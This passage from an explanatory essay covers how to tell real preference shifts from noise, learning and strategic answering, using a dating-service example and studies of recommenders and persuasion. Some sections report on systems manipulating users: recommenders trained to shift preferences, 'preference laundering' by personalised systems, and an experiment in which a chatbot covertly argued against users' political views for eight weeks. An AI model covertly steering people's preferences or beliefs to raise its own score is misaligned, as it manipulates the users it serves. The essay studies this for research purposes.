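The rule that requires agreement has a different weakness. It allows a plan only if, in every cognitive state they could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Even a state that only manipulation would produce can therefore rule out a plan, and in Bob's case this leaves inaction as the only option. Philosophers haven't settled whose preferences should count over time, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition works everywhere. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without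 such a theory.

Carroll had earlier tested a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences on simulated users, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). An ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users had after it influenced them, but −0.08 by their original preferences. The version with the penalty scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. The penalty therefore reduced apparent satisfaction but served users' original preferences much better, although the researchers had decided how the simulated users' preferences would respond.

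### Replies that allow some influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a system following the agreement rule would often do nothing. They consider influence unavoidable and want developers to limit it. Their model represents a person's beliefs and preferences separately, so in principle it could distinguish correcting Nora's mistake from changing her weights. The system pursues her well-being within several limits, including how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs, how much conflict it may create between her short-term wants and longer-term values, and how dissatisfied she may be in hindsight.

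The last of these limits uses the preferences Nora ends up with. If misleading articles had persuaded her, she would be content in hindsight and the system would pass. The limit on the size of the shift would then have to protect her, but it could also block a large, helpful change. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch, and a system would still have to infer both beliefs and preferences from behaviour.

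*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a system should follow legitimate changes in preferences, such as those that come from deliberating over all the information, and might ignore others. To tell them apart, the developer would again have to know why Nora changed her mind.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations whose norms change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually builds its own objectives into what its users want. Both are arguments about what could happen, and evidence from real users is harder to interpret.

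### Recommendations and tastes

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) was an early attempt to show that recommenders change preferences. In three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes, participants saw false predicted ratings, and their own ratings moved towards the predictions. They rated the programmes straight after watching, so faulty memory can't explain much of the shift.

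The result shows that a recommender can distort its own training data, because it may later be trained on ratings it influenced. The result is weaker evidence that people's enjoyment changed. The researchers called the effect anchoring, meaning that people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. Someone who would have given a programme three stars might give it four after seeing a high prediction, without enjoying it any more. The group later tested in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) whether different rating displays could reduce the bias.

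Recommendations can also change what people choose without changing their tastes, by drawing their attention to an option or giving them information about it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, found that recommendations raised viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. A user who trusts the site may reasonably take a recommendation as a sign that they would enjoy the film.

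Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate these effects from taste at Netflix. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans, and assumed that viewers choose among titles by

value = fit with the viewer's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

They estimated the bonus from differences in what Netflix recommended to viewers who otherwise looked alike to its system. They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million people, in which Netflix randomly made some categories more prominent and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at .86 with what they did watch.

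Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that a Netflix viewer watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average viewer watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 7% was the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer, and 42% came from recommending titles to viewers on whom a recommendation has a larger effect. Recommendations therefore caused almost half of the gap, and a company that treated all viewing as evidence of taste would mistake that effect for preference.

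This is good evidence that salience and information can change behaviour without changing tastes, but it doesn't show that tastes stay the same. The model infers a viewer's tastes from what they have watched. If Netflix recommends a dating show and the viewer then seeks out others, the model records a change in taste, whether they discovered that they had always liked such shows or came to like them. The bonus also combines awareness with information, and Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about whether viewers are better off.

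### When the algorithm changes instead

Someone's behaviour can also change for months because a platform has learned more about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, in which 28 celebrities recorded messages telling people to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had seen one.

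In a sample of 200,000 people, night-time use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues suggest that the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos. On this account, the users' tastes didn't change; the reminders revealed that these people already liked such videos, and the algorithm adjusted.

Their main evidence comes from splitting what people watched into two parts:

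videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommendations watched

After the campaign, the algorithm recommended more from categories related to celebrity entertainment. It would also have done so if users' tastes had shifted toward celebrities, but then users should have watched a larger share of the celebrity-related videos they saw. The share they watched rose across nearly all categories, with no significant link to how closely a category was related to celebrities. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same.

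The live-stream result is evidence against a general fondness for the platform as the explanation, and the overall pattern suggests that the algorithm adapted rather than that users changed, though it is not conclusive. When an algorithm recommends more of a category, the extra videos may suit the user less well, which would lower the share watched and could hide a growing taste for that category. The size of the effect is also surprising. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from the additional people who received one, a single short video would have nearly doubled their night-time use. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out a change in the users.

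### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these studies nobody set out to change people's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did so deliberately. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

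- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- **Open persuasion.** People used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.
- **Control.** People used the ordinary chatbot and finished with a conversation about autumn.

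Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. For a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the share of people on the side the chatbot argued for was about 1 percentage point higher after covert persuasion and 21 points higher after the open conversation. The 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

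Covert persuasion had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Among those who did see an argument, views shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than they did after the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, people in the covert group found their chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

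The tenfold difference may overstate the lasting advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it. In a pilot on social media, described below, the effect of persuasion fell by about 40% in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast, it would fall to about 0.21 standard deviations, still six times the covert effect.

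The experiment is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, but it doesn't test the danger Carroll and colleagues describe. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction to argue and wasn't trained to find whatever change in its users would raise its score. A system trained that way might choose subjects that come up every day.

We also can't tell from this design whether people's preferences shifted or they learned something. All three questions were about whether people supported some form of guaranteed income. Someone might have come to support it because they now believed it would reduce poverty, or because poverty had come to matter more to them. They might also have based their answers on the arguments they had just read. The researchers didn't ask what people thought a basic income would do, or how much they cared about its effects. They did ask whether people had learned something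 from the conversation, but someone can learn a fact and change their mind for another reason.

Measuring confidence would also have been useful. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days. A less confident person may give a milder answer even if their values haven't changed.

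The social media pilot came closer to separating beliefs from preferences. Velez and colleagues paid the same pool of participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave a random half a one-sided case that social media benefits mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was 0.19 standard deviations lower in the one-sided group than in the balanced group, and agreement that too much of it harms young people was 0.18 lower. Support for banning it for under-16s was only 0.05 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

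If people had come to care less about protecting children, we might expect support for a ban to fall at least as much as belief in the harm. The pattern looks more like learning, though from a selective account of the evidence. But support for a ban also depends on people's views about parents, freedom and enforcement. If only a quarter of a change in belief carried over into support, a fall of 0.19 in belief would lower support by about 0.05, too little for the pilot to distinguish from no change.

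## Designs that separate learning from a shift

Velez and colleagues would have learned more if they had asked what people thought a basic income would do, but no single question detects a preference shift. Researchers have to test the other explanations for a changed answer and see how much of the change is left. For Nora's June list, there are five others, and a researcher could take them in this order:

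1. To measure noise, ask the same question twice before anything happens.
2. To keep recalibration from looking like a change, ask for comparisons, or have people rate a fixed example alongside their own criteria.
3. To remove the reason for strategic adjustment, offer choices between options that people are sure to get, and carry some of them out.
4. To measure learning about the options, give another group the same information without the acceptance or rejection.
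5. To measure learning about oneself, give another group the experience without the acceptance or rejection.

Suppose Nora rates the importance of patience at 5 and then 6 in two January surveys, and at 8 in June. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 1, the gap between a new answer and the average of two earlier ones has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/2), or about 1.22. Noise alone would then produce a gap of 2.5 or more for about 4% of people. Noise is therefore an unlikely explanation for Nora's change, but a service with 1,000 users should expect about 40 such changes from people whose preferences stayed the same. The second January answer also helps with regression to the mean, because researchers can pick people by their first answer and measure change from their second, after the regression has happened.

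To check for recalibration, the service could ask Nora to rate how much patience matters to Anna, an invented woman who ends relationships over a single lost temper. If Nora's rating falls from 9 in January to 7 in June, she is probably using the scale differently, because Anna hasn't changed. Asking which of two men Nora would rather meet avoids the scale. But people weigh attributes differently when they choose than when they rate, so the researcher needs to use the same format both times.

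*To Each Their Own* (2025) provides a useful model for limiting strategic adjustment. Workers said whether they wanted some information and how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to have that choice followed. They had a 1 in 10 chance of entering a group in which their answers counted, under rules that made honest answers their best choice. The matching service could show Nora 20 pairs of men who have agreed to meet anyone it sends, then pick one of her choices at random and arrange a date with him. She can't be turned down, so she gains nothing by choosing the man who seems easier to get. He can still refuse a second date, so a little strategic adjustment may remain.

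Researchers testing the effect of information also need to decide who receives it, because people who seek it out may respond differently from those who don't. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), participants first said which information about vaccines they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned some to receive what they had chosen and others to receive information they hadn't chosen. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly and let the researchers see how information affected people who would have avoided it. A matching service could likewise tell a random group how rarely attractive members reply. But Nora also learns something about herself from a rejection, which she couldn't learn from a general statistic.

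Learning about oneself is the hardest explanation to test, because it differs from a shift only in how much Nora would have enjoyed an evening in January that she never had. A researcher could give her that evening by having the service hold dinners in January and June, seat people at random without letting them accept or reject anyone, and ask how much they enjoyed each companion.

Suppose each extra point of patience adds half a point to Nora's enjoyment at both dinners, but in June she says patience matters more to her than she said in January. She has learned about a taste she already had. If patience adds 0.2 points in January and 0.5 in June, her reactions have changed, which looks more like a shift. Stigler and Becker could reply that she has only become better at talking to patient men. The January dinner might also have changed her, so the service should invite some people only in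 June. With a dozen companions at each dinner, the estimates would be too noisy to distinguish learning from a shift in Nora alone, but they could show an average change in a large group.

### Using true figures to separate beliefs from tastes

Economists have worked out the information test in most detail. Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, used it to ask how far students choose a degree subject for the pay and how far for other reasons. Their analysis, which Wiswall and Zafar (2011) first circulated as a working paper, covers 488 students at New York University who took a 90-minute online survey in 2010:

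1. Students gave the percentage chance that they would graduate in each of four groups of subjects, or drop out. For each outcome they also estimated their own future earnings, ability and working hours, their chance of marrying, and their spouse's earnings.
2. The researchers showed them true figures for the earnings and employment of Americans with degrees in each field.
3. Students answered the questions about themselves again.

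Many students had been badly wrong about pay. On average, they overestimated by 31% what 30-year-old women with economics or business degrees earned, which was $60,730. After seeing the true figures, most students revised their stated chances of graduating in at least some subjects, but about a third revised none.

A simplified version of the model shows how two sets of answers can separate beliefs from tastes:

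log odds of economics over humanities = taste + b × log(expected pay in economics ÷ expected pay in humanities)

Here b measures how strongly pay affects the choice, and taste covers everything else. Subtracting the first answers from the second gives

change in log odds = b × change in log(expected pay ratio)

Taste drops out because it was the same both times, so the researchers can estimate b from the changes and then use the first equation to work out each student's taste.

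For example, suppose a student expects economics to pay 1.5 times as much as humanities, and thinks she is half as likely to graduate in it. Seeing the true figures lowers her expected pay ratio to 1.2. Her odds of choosing economics over humanities then fall from 0.50 to 0.35 if b is 1.6, but only to 0.48 if b is 0.15.

Wiswall and Zafar estimated both of these values of b. When they compared different students before the information, b was about 1.6. When they compared the same students before and after it, b was 0.15, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .14). It rose to about 0.28 when they left out changes of more than $50,000 in expected earnings. They conclude that students who like a subject also expect to earn more from it, so part of the apparent effect of pay in a comparison between students is an effect of taste. With b at 0.15, the student in the example would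 still favour humanities by about two to one if both subjects paid the same.

### What the subtraction assumes

The design assumes that tastes stay the same between the two sets of answers, which is plausible because only a few minutes passed. It also assumes that the figures affect choices only through the beliefs that the researchers measured. This second assumption would fail if, for example, a student inferred from high salaries that the work must be dull, because the researchers didn't ask about that. Wiswall and Zafar reduced the risk by asking about many other things, but they acknowledge that they can't test this assumption directly.

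Reading about salaries could also make pay seem more important, which would change b. Dietrich and List would call that a preference change, since pay has become more salient. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews the design of such studies. One common precaution is to give the comparison group different information on the same topic, so that both groups have pay in mind and differ only in their beliefs about it.

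Noise has to be small and unrelated to the changes in belief. To measure it, Wiswall and Zafar asked another 115 students for their expected earnings twice without giving them any information. They estimated that noise made up only 1.6% of the variation in the revisions. That is probably too low, because a student who has just typed a figure can remember it and type it again.

A subtler problem is that dividing the total change in odds by the total change in expected pay can misstate the average effect if people differ in how much pay matters to them. Suppose Ana cares a lot about pay and has already looked it up, so the figures raise her expected pay in economics by only 10%, and her odds of choosing economics rise by 20%. Ben cares little and has never checked. His expected pay rises by 40% and his odds by 4%. The effect per 1% of pay is 2 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, an average of 1.05. Dividing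 the totals gives 24 ÷ 50 = 0.48, because Ben's expected pay changed four times as much as Ana's and so he gets four times the weight.

In *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, Balla-Elliott (2023) reanalysed six experiments with a method that gives every participant equal weight. In five of them, the estimated effect of beliefs on choices was larger than under the standard method. For Wiswall and Zafar's students, it rose from 0.32 (already above the working paper's 0.15) to 0.87, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5. Students' tastes may therefore account for much less of the original 1.6 than the working paper suggests.

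This matters for detecting a shift. Wiswall and Zafar assume that tastes are fixed and estimate the effect of beliefs. A researcher looking for a shift would instead take that effect from an information experiment, use it to predict how far a person's answer should move after feedback, and subtract that prediction from the actual change. Suppose a 10-point fall in how reliable Nora thinks attractive men are should lower her rating of looks by 2 points out of 100. If her belief falls by 10 points and her rating by 9, beliefs about reliability leave 7 points unexplained. If the true effect of beliefs is twice the estimate, only 5 points are unexplained.

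Balla-Elliott also points out that researchers can test the model, because it implies that people whose beliefs don't change shouldn't change their choices, apart from any trend that everyone shares. If Nora's opinion of the available men is the same in June as in January but her criteria have changed, learning about the options is a poor explanation.

### Correcting false feedback

A researcher can also give someone a false belief and then correct it. Suppose the service tells Nora that eight of the ten men she liked have turned her down, and she lowers her rating of how much looks matter from 8 to 6. The service then admits that none of them had seen her profile. This resembles Elster's test of sending the labourer home, except that it restores a person's earlier belief instead of returning them to where they lived.

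If her rating returns to 8, the drop to 6 depended on the false belief, but we still wouldn't know whether she had thought worse of good-looking men or only of her chances with them. If her rating stays at 6, her preference may have shifted, but she may also still hold the false belief despite the correction.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 204 school and university students. They gave students false reports of success or failure at an unfamiliar task, then explained that they had assigned the results at random. The false reports could still influence how people saw themselves after this explanation. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, note that a more detailed explanation in the same study removed more of this influence than a standard one did.

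Greenspan and Loftus tested corrections using a video in which a thief steals a wallet. They asked some of their 373 participants leading questions that implied the thief had taken a camera. About a week after an ordinary explanation of the deception, some people still gave the false answer. In a second experiment, with 439 participants, the effect disappeared when the explanation named the false details. The service should therefore tell Nora exactly what it made up, not just that some of her feedback was inaccurate. But a rejection is much more personal than a misremembered wallet, so even a detailed correction might work less well for her.

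People can also accept a correction completely and keep the attitude that came from the false claim. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found in three experiments that negative political information kept affecting attitudes even when it was corrected immediately. An earlier work with the same title (Thorson, 2013) reports that this happened even when people fully believed the correction. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people draw further conclusions from a false claim, for instance about someone's character after reading that they committed fraud. Nora might conclude from eight rejections that she is plain. She may still think so after learning that the rejections never happened, because she has spent a month noticing her flaws in the mirror.

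Before calling a lasting change a shift, the service therefore has to ask Nora what she now believes about the rejections, about herself and about the men. It also has to deal with the possibility that she remembers answering 6 and wants to be consistent. Two additions help:

- **A delayed question.** After two months she is less likely to remember her answer. She may also have forgotten the correction, so the service should ask about her beliefs again at the same time.
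- **New options.** If she chooses between men whose profiles she has never seen, she has no earlier choice to repeat. A remembered rating of 6 could still guide her, but she would have to apply it to every pair.

If the service collects enough answers over those months, it can also check whether their direction was predictable. The earlier cautions about biased expectations still apply.

The service can delay its questions, but it should tell participants promptly that the rejection was false. Under the American Psychological Association's guidelines, as Greenspan and Loftus describe them, researchers may use deception only when a study's likely value justifies it, and should explain it as soon as possible. This limits what the method can show, because a few weeks of false rejection may be too short to produce the kind of shift that years of real rejection would.

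### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose a matching service combines these tests in one experiment. It randomly divides 1,000 users into four groups of 250, and all of them browse the same profiles and pick ten people they like. The service measures how much looks matter to each user, on a scale from 0 to 100, using choices between members who have agreed to meet anyone. It takes this measurement twice before the experiment, once after four weeks, and once after five.

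- **No feedback.** Users hear nothing about the people they picked.
- **Information only.** Users learn how often members with highly rated photographs reply to messages and cancel dates.
- **True feedback.** Users get the same information and learn which of their ten picks want to meet them. On average, two do.
- **False feedback, later corrected.** Users get the same information and hear that two of their ten picks want to meet them, although the service hasn't asked anyone. After the four-week survey, it explains exactly what it made up.

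The table gives the average change in the importance of looks since the start. All the figures are invented.

| Group | After four weeks | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −2 | −2 |
| Information only | −5 | −5 |
| True feedback | −11 | −11 |
| False feedback, later corrected | −11 | −7 |

The service formed the groups at random, so noise and regression to the mean should affect them about equally and cancel out when we subtract one group's results from another's.

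| Comparison | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, compared with the start | −2 − 0 = −2 | Browsing, answering again and the passing of time |
| Information only, compared with no feedback | −5 − (−2) = −3 | The general information |
| True feedback, compared with information only | −11 − (−5) = −6 | Personal acceptance and rejection |
| False feedback, before and after correction | −11 − (−7) = −4 | The part that depended on believing the feedback |
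| Corrected group, compared with information only | −7 − (−5) = −2 | The part that survived the correction |

Before the correction, false feedback had the same effect as true feedback. If both worked in the same way, about 4 points of the 6-point drop that personal feedback caused in the importance of looks depended on what people believed about how others had responded to them, and the other 2 points of the drop remained after they stopped believing it.

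Those 2 points may have causes other than a preference shift. Some users may not have believed the correction, since they had just learned that the service was willing to lie to them. Others may have remembered their earlier answers or kept a low opinion of their own looks. Users may also have learned from the invented rejections how much rejection hurts them, so a user who now avoids people likely to reject her could be acting on accurate knowledge of herself.

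The 4 points are ambiguous too. They came back with the correction, so they weren't a lasting shift, but users may have been learning about good-looking people or adjusting to their chances of a second date. Rejection may also have actually made looks matter less to them for as long as they believed they had been rejected. The preference change Elster describes, in which a fox stops liking grapes it can't reach, might likewise reverse once the grapes are within reach.

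The 2-point remainder may be due to chance. If changes vary between users with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 250 has a standard error of about 1.3. The 6-point effect of personal feedback would be clear, and the 3-point effect of information would be just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the remainder wouldn't be. To detect it reliably, the service would need about 880 users in each group. Because a shift is estimated by subtracting several other effects, it will often be the smallest quantity in the experiment and the hardest to measure.

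If the service recruits enough people and the 2-point difference appears again three months later in choices between members nobody has seen before, remembered answers would be a poor explanation. Lingering beliefs would also be less likely if the difference remains among users who say they believed the correction and who rate their own looks as they did at the start. The service didn't choose those users at random, so they might differ from the rest in other ways. Even so, this pattern would be reasonable evidence for a shift, or for learning about one's own reactions.

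None of the four groups went on a date arranged by chance, so the experiment can't separate those last two. To do that, the service would have to add the dinners described earlier. The experiment also can't explain one person's change. If Nora's figure falls by 20 after true feedback, we know that the average in her group fell by 11, but not how much of her own change came from noise, information or rejection. Opposite shifts can even offset each other in the average, if rejection makes some people care less about looks and others care more.

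### How to use the earlier and later answers

The right way to combine two answers depends on why they differ.

| Diagnosis | What a service should do | What a researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Average the answers | Compare the change with the change between two baseline answers |
| Recalibration | Convert both answers to one scale, using fixed examples | Analyse comparisons instead of raw ratings |
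| Strategic adjustment | Keep the earlier answer as what the person wants, and estimate their chances separately | Report a change in behaviour, with no change in preference |
| Learning about the options | Use the later answer until the options change | Report which beliefs changed, and by how much |
| Learning about oneself | Use the later answer for whatever the person has tried, and stay unsure about the rest | Treat the earlier answer as a poor forecast |
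| Preference shift | Use the later answer for new choices if the person endorses it, and keep the earlier one on record | Give results by both answers |

A simple average is right only if nothing but noise separates the answers. Suppose that when users answer twice in a week, the variance of the change is 2, and that over five months it is 3. If noise explains all of the weekly change, each answer has a noise variance of 1, and real change over five months has a variance of 3 − 2 = 1. To estimate what a user wants now, the service should give the two answers these weights:

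weight on the later answer = (noise variance + variance of real change) ÷ (2 × noise variance + variance of real change)

The later answer therefore gets a weight of (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds, and the earlier answer gets one third. With no real change, each would get one half. The formula assumes that real changes are as likely to be increases as decreases, so the service should first subtract any average change that all users share.

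Learning about the options needs more careful handling than the table shows. If Nora ranked education lower because the graduates she met were dull, she still wants good conversation. The service should store that aim along with her new ranking. If a group of entertaining graduates joins in September, the service can then move education back up without waiting for her to meet them by chance.

If the service concludes that a preference has shifted, it also has to ask whether it caused the shift. If rejections it arranged made Nora easier to please, her later satisfaction is a poor measure of how well it has served her. It should judge its past conduct at least partly by her January answer, even if it uses her June answer to choose her next introduction.

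The service often won't know which diagnosis is right, but it can look for someone who scores well by both sets of weights. Marcus and Daniel each score 28 by one set of Nora's weights and 24 by the other. Leo, a new member who scores 7 for both traits, gets (3 × 7) + (1 × 7) = 28 by her January weights and (2 × 7) + (2 × 7) = 28 by her June ones. He matches the better man's score either way, so the service can introduce him without knowing what happened to her in the spring. Her reaction to Leo won't show which weights are right, though, because his score is the same by both. To find that out, the service would have to introduce her to men whose scores differ between the two sets, and accept that one of those evenings will probably be worse.
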